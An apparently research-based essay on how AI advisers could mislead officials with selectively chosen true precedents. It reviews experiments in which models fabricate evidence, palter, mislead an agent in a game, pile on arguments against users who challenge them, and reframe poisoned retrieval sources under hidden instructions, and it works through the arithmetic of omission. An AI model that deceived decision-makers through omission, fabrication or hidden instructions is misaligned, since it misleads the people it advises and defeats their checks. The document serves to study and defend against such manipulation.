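None of these studies tests historical analogy as a separate strategy for AI systems. The debate prompt in the *Science* experiments listed "appeal to history" as one of 13 elements that a model could combine, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The information prompt, which was the most successful strategy, told models to use analogies to explain abstract ideas and to cite experts, so it also mixed several kinds of evidence. None of the ten strategies that Chen and colleagues rated concerns history.

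The closest study, *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2022), used 336 arguments that the researchers had prepared about 12 British policy issues. Each argument used one of 14 rhetorical elements, including comparisons with history, and participants judged which of two opposing arguments was more persuasive. The average differences between elements were modest, while arguments that used the same element differed much more. Blair and colleagues cite the study for the strength of appeals to authority, but some of those appeals were among the weakest arguments of all.

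In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) reanalysed the 13,268 comparisons with a method that adjusts for other features of each text. Appeals to authority were again the most persuasive and personal attacks the least, so an argument from historical precedent would have to be very persuasive to match one from expert opinion.

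To isolate precedent, researchers could have one model argue for the same side of the same issue and vary only the evidence it may use. For the border dispute, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Evidence allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Past cases and how they ended | The Åland Islands settlement |
| Statistics | Figures, with no single case described | The share of border disputes that led to war |
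| Expert opinion | The judgement of named authorities | A former ambassador's view of the neighbour's aims |
| Reasons only | None | The argument that a settlement would free troops for other borders |
| Control | None | A page on an unrelated subject |

The group that reads only reasons is essential, because about half of the effect of President Richards's Munich analogy seemed to come from giving any reason at all. Except for those that give only reasons, the briefings should also be the same length and contain the same number of checkable claims. Otherwise, the briefings with precedents might be more persuasive simply because they contain more facts.

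Written briefings would suit the purpose better than conversations, at least at first. They resemble what ministers read, and the researchers could check every sentence before anyone saw it and check that the writing was equally good in each group. The *Nature* study tested the importance of facts by forbidding its models to use them. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model worse at arguing in general. Giving the models some evidence to work with would reduce this problem, though it would remain in the group without evidence.

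The experiment would need many issues, with several briefings for each type of evidence, because Blumenau and Lauderdale found large differences between arguments of the same type. Judging by the spread of answers in the *Science* experiments, it would also need roughly 1,100 people per group to detect a difference of two points between two groups, and about four times as many to detect a difference of one point.

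The researchers should measure readers' support for the policy, whether they accept the lesson of the precedent, and whether they think the two cases are alike. If support rose but neither belief changed, the precedent probably made the advice more appealing without persuading readers through the comparison itself.

Another comparison would test the effect of selecting cases. Before the experiment, historians could list, say, 30 comparable disputes. Some participants would read about the three cases that the model chose to support its side, and others about three drawn at random from the list. If the chosen cases persuaded people much more, the adviser's persuasive power would come from leaving out the other cases.

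## Steering people with true statements

Nobody has yet measured how much of an AI adviser's persuasive power comes from the cases it leaves out. The closest evidence is from experiments in which a language model had to argue for conspiracy theories, most of them false. In one study the model had to use only accurate claims, and it still persuaded people, though much less than when it could lie. The participants were American adults judging whether something had happened, so the experiments did not test whether an AI system can mislead people with accurate precedents, or whether it can mislead officials.

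*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to chat with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, after which they rated their confidence again. The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o, and half of their conversations lasted less than six minutes.

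| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

A second model with web access scored the claims for accuracy, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Here, claims that scored below 40 out of 100 counted as false.

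In the first two studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, and the model changed beliefs about as much, on average, by arguing for a theory as by arguing against it. But large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

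People did not seem to notice when the model misled them. In the first study, those who heard the case for the theory rated the model about as unbiased as the others did. They also thought its arguments were stronger and said it gave them more new information.

### What the truth rule cost the model

In the third study, the prompt required the model to use accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. The effect of arguing for a theory fell by about 62%, from 11.9 points to 4.55.

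Part of the loss came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the effect it had without the rule. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall loss largely to the model changing sides, but weaker arguments alone would have reduced its effect by 36%, slightly more than half of the total loss.

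The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister the third study, and they compared separate samples instead of randomly assigning people to the truth rule. People in the third study were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. However, the model was about as successful at arguing against the theories in all three studies, so the third group was probably not just harder to persuade in general.

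A bigger problem in applying the result is that the rule replaced explicit permission to invent evidence. Most prompts contain no instruction about truth, and none of the studies tested such a prompt. Adding a rule to an ordinary prompt might therefore make less difference.

### Paltering

Costello and colleagues think the remaining effect came from paltering, misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully state that the agency can't find its original Apollo 11 tapes and probably wiped them, and that American prestige depended on beating the Soviet Union. It would leave out the surviving television recordings and the hundreds of kilograms of Moon rock.

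Researchers who study language models have begun to treat paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as a separate fault. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists it separately from empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims. *JANUS* (2026), which tests how models pursuing a goal distort facts, draws on older human studies that found that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how readers interpret true information.

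The evidence that GPT-4o paltered is indirect. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points in the third study, about the same as in that study as a whole, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies, where the model could lie. False claims therefore probably did not cause most of the increase, which agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found about political issues. But the researchers did not record what the model left out, so it could also have persuaded people by sounding confident. About 2% of the theories were rated true, so a few participants were right to believe them more.

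Under the truth rule, 5.9% of the model's claims were false when it argued for a theory and 4.0% were false when it argued against one. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would therefore find the two advisers nearly equally accurate, although one was usually leading people away from the truth.

Models can also palter, or mislead with true statements, without being told to. In *Trilemma* (2026), which tests how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, one agent gave a colleague true reasons for a decision but withheld the personal reason behind it. Before sending the message, it wrote in its reasoning, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." A tactful person might do the same. But a model that has learned to do this to protect someone's privacy could also do it in a briefing, where the missing reason might matter a great deal.

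### Whether a truth rule would protect a minister

The third study gives some reason for optimism, because a short instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by well over half and made no clear difference to how well it argued against them.

Developers can also build similar behaviour into a model. In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed their instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and 41% to 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of its conversations. It usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

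But a truth rule would probably protect a minister less from slanted precedents. The researchers' fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so accurate evidence mostly counted against them, and a model that looked for such evidence sometimes abandoned its position. In the border dispute, a model told to argue for resistance could cite Munich, and one told to argue for negotiation could cite Versailles. Both events happened, so each model would have enough true material to keep arguing its assigned side.

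In that respect, an adviser with many precedents to draw on is more like the model that argued against conspiracy theories, which the truth rule barely affected. The four accurate histories of the Second World War also influenced readers in opposite directions. No experiment has tested a truth rule on a policy question where both sides have plenty of true evidence, so it is unknown how much persuasiveness an adviser would lose in that case.

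Correcting the record might not help much either. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them. A second model, which had the whole transcript and the first model's secret instructions, then rebutted each false claim. In the first two studies, belief fell to 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. The correction worked well against falsehoods, but an adviser who misleads with true statements leaves few false claims to rebut, and a minister's staff would not normally see an adviser's hidden instructions.

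People were also more careful about what they said in public than about what they believed. Participants in the fourth study wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the model. The model greatly changed what they were willing to post when it argued against a theory but had little effect when it argued for one, even with models that were equally good at changing beliefs in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people feared sharing something false would hurt their reputations. A minister who repeats a true precedent doesn't take that risk, so the same caution would be less likely to stop a slanted precedent from spreading.

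### Reframed evidence and poisoned sources

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, reports an experiment closer to an official's work than one about conspiracy theories. Participants did an artificial task in which the researchers knew the right decision, using a decision-support system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. Some used a neutral version of the system, while others used a version with corrupted documents among its sources and hidden instructions to reframe the evidence it found.

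The manipulated system reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents made the decisions on people's behalf, accuracy fell by up to 28 points. After seeing new evidence, agents corrected their first decision in 93% of cases, compared with 40% for people.

*The Illusion of Choice* tested bad sources and slanted framing together, so it doesn't show how much of the 50-point drop came from framing. A reader given a false document will make mistakes however fairly the system presents it. The result is better evidence about the effect of controlling all the information a reader gets than about the effect of a slanted summary of an honest archive.

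Even after the researchers disclosed that the system might have been manipulated, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation. About 30% of those who had used the neutral system wrongly thought it had been manipulated. If half of all systems were manipulated, a person who judged a system to be manipulated would be right about two-thirds of the time. The agents had an even higher false-alarm rate, at 48%.

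Other studies have looked at framing without poisoning the sources or instructing the model to mislead. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment with product reviews. Summaries by language models changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases, usually making it more positive, and people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after the original. Some of these summaries may simply have been inaccurate. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), help from a model changed an average of 27.58% of people's decisions, but the changes were harmful in only 2.81% of cases.

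Models often change people's decisions through their choice of words, and most of those changes seem harmless when nobody is trying to cause harm. Neither study shows how much more harm there would be if someone tried to cause it.

### A game in which one AI misled another

In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) built an AI system to steer characters in a text-based fantasy game, and counted how often it lied. A small Llama model played the characters, which had assigned values and goals, such as gathering wealth or exploring. The system answered the characters' questions and tried to get them to act against those values and goals.

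The characters acted in keeping with their profiles in 39.3% of games without an adviser and 32.0% of games with the deceptive adviser. Starace and Soule classified 88.5% of the adviser's replies as misdirection, meaning true statements that drew attention to the action it was promoting, and 10.5% as fabrication. The rest were failed replies.

A companion paper, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), gives a higher misdirection figure of 95.8% for the same system. The lower figure is better supported, because the original paper gives the counts behind it and Starace's doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), repeats it.

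Even 88.5% may be too high. In one scene, a knight is asking for volunteers to patrol a road, and a character asks how far away the knight is. Instead of answering, the adviser says that joining the patrols would bring a steady income and perhaps uncover treasure. Starace and Soule count this as misdirection, but the part of the scene they print mentions no pay or treasure. They also define omission as a separate kind of deception but do not count it, although it is the kind most relevant to selective precedent.

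The 7.3-point drop is also hard to interpret. The comparison group had no adviser, so part of the drop could come from simply having one. The targets were language models with simple goals, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people.

Characters who wanted to explore followed the adviser's suggestions least often, in 58% of cases, yet their success rate fell the most, by 15.1 percentage points. A minister who rejects most of an adviser's suggestions could likewise still be harmed by the few they accept.

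### Ten interventions, three successes

A simple model shows how much an adviser can gain by leaving cases out. Suppose a minister is considering a military intervention, and of ten comparable interventions, three succeeded and seven failed. The adviser wants the minister to intervene, so its briefing describes the three successes accurately and omits the seven failures.

Before reading it, the minister has no idea how often such interventions succeed, and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the minister then sees *s* successes in a random sample of *n* cases, Bayes' rule gives an expected chance of success of

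(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Three successes in three cases give an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8, while three in ten give 4/12, or 0.33. (The second estimate is slightly above the actual rate, 0.3, because the prior pulls it towards one half.) By leaving out seven cases, the adviser has more than doubled the minister's estimate without saying anything false.

The minister mistakenly treats the three cases as a random sample. Someone who knows that ten cases exist, and that the adviser always shows the successes, can work out that the other seven failed and also arrive at 0.33.

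In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed why a suspicious reader can force an adviser to be open. Suppose the minister assumes that any case missing from the briefing was a failure. If seven of the ten interventions had succeeded and the adviser mentioned only three of them, the minister's estimate would be 0.33. Mentioning all seven would raise it to 8/12, or 0.67, so an adviser who wants an intervention will mention all seven. However many successes there are, this adviser does best by showing every one, so the minister can treat silence about a case as evidence of failure.

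This protection depends on what the minister knows. The most important thing is the number of cases. Suppose the minister knows that the adviser shows every success, but thinks it equally likely that there have been three cases or ten. With a uniform prior, the chance of exactly three successes is 1/4 if there are three cases and 1/11 if there are ten. Seeing three successes therefore makes it more likely that there were only three cases, with a probability of 11/15. The minister's estimate is then

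(11/15 × 0.8) + (4/15 × 0.33) = 0.68

This minister is suspicious, reasons perfectly, and initially considered the truth as likely as the alternative, but still reaches an answer about twice as large as the right one.

A page limit also weakens the protection. Suppose the minister knows that there are ten cases but the briefing has room for only three. An adviser with eight successes and an adviser with three would send the same page, so the minister learns only that at least three interventions succeeded. Averaging the estimates for three to ten successes gives 0.63.

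| What the minister knows or assumes | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|
| The three cases are a random sample | 0.80 |
| There were either three cases or ten, and the adviser shows every success | 0.68 |
| There were ten cases, and the adviser shows successes but has room for only three | 0.63 |
| There were ten cases, and the adviser shows every success | 0.33 |
| The outcomes of all ten | 0.33 |

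The minister also needs to know which way the adviser leans, which hidden instructions like those in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues would conceal. The adviser must also know how all ten cases ended. An honest adviser who had found only five of them, including the three successes, would estimate 4/7, or 0.57. A minister who assumed that every missing case was a failure would mistake an incomplete search for a deliberate omission. The false alarms in *The Illusion of Choice* show that people sometimes suspect a system that has done nothing wrong.

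The people who talked to GPT-4o about conspiracy theories rated it as fairly unbiased while it was trying to mislead them, so many of them were probably closer to the trusting reader who expects 0.8.

### When suspicion is not enough

An adviser who chooses in advance how to select evidence can steer even a reader who knows exactly how the selection is made. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory to measure how well language models persuade.

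Suppose the minister thinks each plan for an intervention has a 30% chance of success and will approve a plan only if that chance reaches 50%. Without more information, the minister rejects every plan. The adviser announces a test for all plans and promises to report the results honestly. Every plan that would succeed passes the test, but so do three in seven of the plans that would fail. Out of 100 plans, 30 good ones and 30 bad ones pass. The minister knows how the test works, so he or she gives each plan that passes a 50% chance of success and approves it. The test raises approvals from none to 60 in 100, although a perfect test would have justified only 30.

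The theory assumes that the adviser can commit to a method and that the reader knows the method. A human adviser may find it hard to make that commitment credible. Commitment is easier for a language model because it can apply the same instructions to thousands of briefings, and a government could require the supplier to publish those instructions. Publishing them would help the minister interpret a briefing, but a lenient test would still produce more approvals than a strict one.

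Cheng and You had language models try to change another model's opinion on topics from online debates. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were more persuasive and better at adapting what they disclosed as the conversation went on. With extra training, a small Llama model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. The researchers had 45 people review 149 conversations and found that the listening model generally changed its opinions in reasonable ways. This is some evidence that models can learn to disclose information strategically, but the listener was always a small model rather than a person with a decision to make.

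A minister's simplest defence is to ask the adviser how many comparable cases there have been and how each one ended. If the adviser says three when the answer is ten, it has told a lie that a truth rule or a fact-checker could catch. But the adviser can also answer truthfully by narrowing what counts as comparable. If the three successes were all on islands and the seven failures were not, it can say that all three comparable island interventions succeeded. The minister would then have to decide whether islands are really different, and an auditor would need an independent list of cases.

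## How professionals and officials respond to AI advice

Whether a minister would think to ask for every comparable case depends on how officials treat AI advice. Many governments already use language models, and researchers have run experiments with people who resemble policymakers more than the usual survey participants do: officer cadets, management consultants, security professionals and State Department staff. The results help show whether officials would yield to an AI adviser, but none of the experiments tested historical precedents, and the one with State Department staff did not involve AI.

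### What officials use the models for

In the summer of 2025, Redbox, a chatbot the British government had built for its own staff, had over 6,000 users and received 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. These figures come from AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which looks at Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In-house tools like Redbox can summarise documents in a note for the Cabinet, which is close to the one-page briefing the minister in the border dispute wanted.

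Some ministers use chatbots themselves. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with them. He gives the model loose thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

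The British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, after a request from *New Scientist*. Most were simple, but one asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were adopting AI so slowly. Any answer to that question has to include a cause, which will suggest a policy, much as the lesson drawn from a historical precedent does.

Governments disagree about how far AI should be involved in official statements. On 29 October 2026, Japan's Digital Agency gave about 180,000 officials a prototype that helps them draft answers to questions in parliament, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026). Officials preparing these answers have very little time to search the government's past answers and supporting documents. A tool that does this search also selects precedents, although these are earlier statements rather than historical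 events such as wars. The agency warns that the tool may present false information convincingly.

Irish government departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to use AI to generate answers for members of parliament or the media, according to Hosford (2026), *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. In Britain, Downing Street had to explain in November 2026 why an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of a speech by the prime minister. It said that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*.

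### Decisions that a chatbot may have influenced

The best-known claim that a chatbot shaped a major policy concerns the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked backwards from the tariff rates to a simple formula based on each country's trade balance with the United States. They found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbot's role is only inferred from this similarity, and AlgorithmWatch itself calls the example "admittedly unprovable". The formula is simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves.

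The chatbots also warned that the formula was crude and risky. If officials did copy it from a chatbot, they left out the warnings, and an honest adviser can do little to prevent that.

*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) describes a second case, an Oval Office meeting between President Trump and Elon Musk in December 2025. An official who was there said Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Musk's chatbot. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes TIME's account, in which Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated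 in the streets, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Trump may already have made up his mind, as Johnson may have when he cited Munich in 1965. Grok's answer was a forecast, not an analogy, but it shows how an accurate answer can favour a decision. Trump asked how Venezuelans would feel about Maduro's capture, the part of the issue most favourable to capturing him. He could have asked who would govern afterwards, or how earlier operations of this kind had turned out.

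The forecast's success may matter more than its content. Maduro's unpopularity was widely known, so a correct answer about it is weak evidence of how good Grok's advice would be on a harder question, but a president who has just been proved right may trust Grok equally on both.

In a third case, the model was wrong. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) describe the episode this way in a letter to Trump, citing CNN's reporting.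 The letter is partisan, but the Democrats had no need to exaggerate this episode.

Staff caught that mistake in time, but only after the report had spread widely. It helped that the report's claim was about a particular ship and was either true or false.

### Cadets who had to identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make the most direct comparison between future officers and the public in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep their own or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether they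 described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also young and had been to university.

In the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. These percentages understate the problem because they seem to include rounds in which the AI system was right and nobody could have followed bad advice. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the system was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the participants, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

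Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Those figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. The public's percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, which is about the number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice. The advice would have been right in roughly 800 of these, and the researchers counted 718 rejections, or about nine in ten. More likely, most of these people had already given the right answer and kept it. The study therefore shows that the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but not whether they were too reluctant to take good advice.

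It is also unclear why the cadets did better. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and mostly lived in other countries. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training made the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

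The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it usually would be outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the description had no connection to whether the recommendation was right. A supplier who assured a ministry that its system was thoroughly tested might therefore influence trained officers more than anyone else.

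The task was also easier than judging a precedent, because a cadet who was unsure could look at the wings again, while a policymaker reading an adviser's analogy can't see which cases were left out.

People can also show caution about AI by delaying. In a crisis simulation that Whyte ran with almost 700 security professionals, participants hesitated when AI was prominent. Hesitating gives an official time to ask someone else, but an official who distrusts the source may delay over good advice as well as bad.

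### Consultants who challenged the model

Consultants in a study of Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4's answers, as guidance on AI usually recommends. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 of the firm's employees used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

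When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 supplied much of the data unasked, and enough of it to overwhelm people into setting aside their own expert judgement.

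These findings describe the model's behaviour and do not show how many consultants gave in. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of participants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged it, which might be a bigger problem than GPT-4's responses to the others.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair. Newer models may behave differently, and if several brands were reasonable choices, a good human analyst might also have defended the first recommendation with more evidence.

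Still, the pattern would be awkward for a minister, because challenging an adviser can produce more evidence for the side it has already chosen. Suppose the minister objects that the neighbour, unlike Hitler, wants only one province. A model that responded as GPT-4 did would add that Hitler had also sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938, each time facing little more than international protest. Both facts are true and relevant, but they make the Munich precedent look stronger without addressing the minister's question, which was whether another precedent would fit better.

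### Flattery that moved people the other way

In an experiment with 1,500 people, advice from a sycophantic AI model moved participants away from their initial leanings on average, according to the abstract reproduced by Human Progress. Participants made choices in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, in that it used agreeable language and mostly offered considerations in favour of what the person already leaned towards. The vast majority of experts the researchers had surveyed predicted a different result.

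A possible reason is that people who lean one way already know the arguments for it. Suppose a minister who is inclined to resist can think of four reasons for resisting and one for negotiating. A flattering model lists the same four reasons for resisting and adds two new ones for negotiating. The list is slanted towards resisting, but the only new reasons in it are for negotiating, so the minister becomes less sure. Nobody has tested whether this happened in the experiment.

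If it is, a mild slant towards an official's existing view does less harm than it seems to, as long as the model still mentions something on the other side. An adviser who wanted to strengthen the minister's resolve would have to leave out the case for negotiating or find reasons for resisting that the minister had not heard. An unfamiliar historical precedent would be a good source of such reasons.

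The result also makes the cadet findings less reassuring. People changed their choices because of advice from a model that mostly agreed with them. Even if the changes were improvements, they show that AI advice can influence people who already have a view.

### The facts that diplomats respond to

Officials have firmer views on foreign policy than the public does, which might make them harder to influence. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) compared 147 US State Department employees, recruited through LinkedIn, with 985 members of the American public. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary countries and chose the one against which military action was more justified. The researchers randomized the countries' features to measure how much each feature affected the choice.

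| Feature of the country | Change among the public, in points | Change among State Department staff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy instead of autocracy | −3.3 | −15.9 |
| US ally | −5.9 | −21.4 |
| High trade with the United States | −0.6 | −7.6 |
| Strong military | +4.1 | −2.1 |
| Christian instead of Muslim majority | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in how often participants chose the country. The effects of religion are too small to distinguish from zero, as are the effects of trade among the public and of military strength among the staff.

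The staff and the public mostly agreed on which factors count against military action, but the staff gave those factors far more weight. Education explains part of the gap. Members of the public who had been to college were 5.4 points less likely to choose a democracy than an autocracy, compared with 1.4 points for those who had not. The staff's preference was still about three times as strong as that of college-educated members of the public.

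Officials with strong principles will be hard to talk out of them, so a precedent that implied attacking an ally would not persuade State Department staff. But the staff's choices also depended more on the facts they were given than the public's did. Telling them a country was an ally changed their choices by over 20 points. An adviser who chooses which facts to mention may therefore have more influence on diplomats than on the public, without having to change anyone's principles.

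Choosing which facts to mention about the target case would rarely sway diplomats, because they already know whether a real neighbour is an ally or holds elections. It could work with the source case, since few officials know what kind of government Finland had in 1921 or how much it traded with Sweden. An adviser could make the Åland Islands settlement seem more or less relevant by mentioning or omitting that two parliamentary governments had reached it. Scholten and Zhirkov did not test either possibility, and their participants were volunteers judging fictional countries.

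### Models that lean without instructions

An adviser can be slanted without anyone intending it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested several language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios, using more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some widely used models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation. All the models were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. They also strongly preferred cooperation, particularly when advising the United States and Britain.

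CSIS names the models only as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. It describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov as a recent announcement, so the test probably dates from early 2025, and the models in use now may lean differently or less. It is also hard to judge from the published summary how strong the leanings are. But the differences between models matter whatever their size, because a department that changed suppliers could get different advice on a crisis without noticing.

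CSIS attributes the differences between countries in what models recommend to the training data. These differences could mislead an official who asks a model to play the other side. If the model is slow to recommend that Russia escalate, a planner might conclude that Russia would be slow to escalate.

The wording of a question can also change the answer, as it did when Li and colleagues described the Capitol riot in two ways. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with context that guidance tells officials to include, such as who will read the briefing. It asked a model to reply to two emails about whether to regulate AI strongly. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured regulation, and the other from the office of the centre-right Friedrich Merz, who was worried about its costs. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge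 uncertainties. In the model's reply to the first office, the evidence favoured strong regulation, and in its reply to the second, the evidence favoured caution, with "medium confidence" each time.

In another test, the model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when told it came from a university institute, and at 0.58 when told the same text came from a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model judged it unlikely that such a group would make the argument. People often reason the other way, because an argument that has persuaded its natural opponents may be unusually good. A minister would want to know if a general known for favouring force had compared the border dispute to Versailles, but a model that marks down arguments from unlikely sources might advise ignoring the comparison.

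AlgorithmWatch says that such reversals were not universal, and that in some cases the model pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular view. The tests show that these reversals can happen but do not measure how often they do. A model whose recommendations lean one way will also not necessarily change an official's mind. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models without instructions to persuade had no detectable effect on the public.

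### How much protection staff and rivals give

The argument that officials are well protected against persuasion relies on the people around them as well as their own knowledge. Ministers have staff who check claims and advisers who disagree with each other, while the volunteers in persuasion experiments had nobody to ask. Johnson, for example, heard Ball's French precedent and Bundy's rebuttal within weeks.

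This protection probably works well against false claims. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, and officials discovered the truth about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. The experiments on analogies suggest that knowledge of the present issue may also help a little. But staff mostly check what is in a briefing, and finding what is missing takes a separate search. AlgorithmWatch notes that people in politics and government work with tight deadlines and limited resources, which also makes chatbots appealing to them, so the staff member who would have done that search by hand may have asked the model instead.

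Briefings also lose caveats as they pass to more senior people. An official might ask a model for precedents, choose two, and pass them to a senior colleague who summarises them for the minister. By then, nobody may remember that there were other precedents. AlgorithmWatch cites a warning by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that no one in such a chain may consider the trade-offs.

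Rival advisers are a better defence, because someone who wants a different outcome has a reason to look for the missing cases. How well this works depends on whether they look in different places. Suppose three offices each have a 20% chance of overlooking the most important counterexample to a proposed policy. If they search independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they put much the same question to the same model, they are likely to overlook the same things, and that chance could be close to 20%. In either case, the minister would see three offices agree and would naturally take it as a good sign.

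When the offices already disagree, a shared model may cause a different problem. In the test with the two German politicians, each office would have gone into the hearing believing that the evidence supported its position. They would still disagree, which is useful, but both would be more confident than the evidence allowed. An official who compared the two replies would see at once that something was wrong, but opposing offices do not usually show each other their briefings beforehand.

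Officials are probably safer than the public from an AI adviser that gets facts wrong, but they may be little safer from one that uses true precedents selectively. Experiments, mainly on cadets in their early twenties, give some support to the first claim. The second is inferred from how officials' defences work. To test it, researchers would have to give serving officials a selective briefing and let them draw on their staff and rivals under a realistic deadline.

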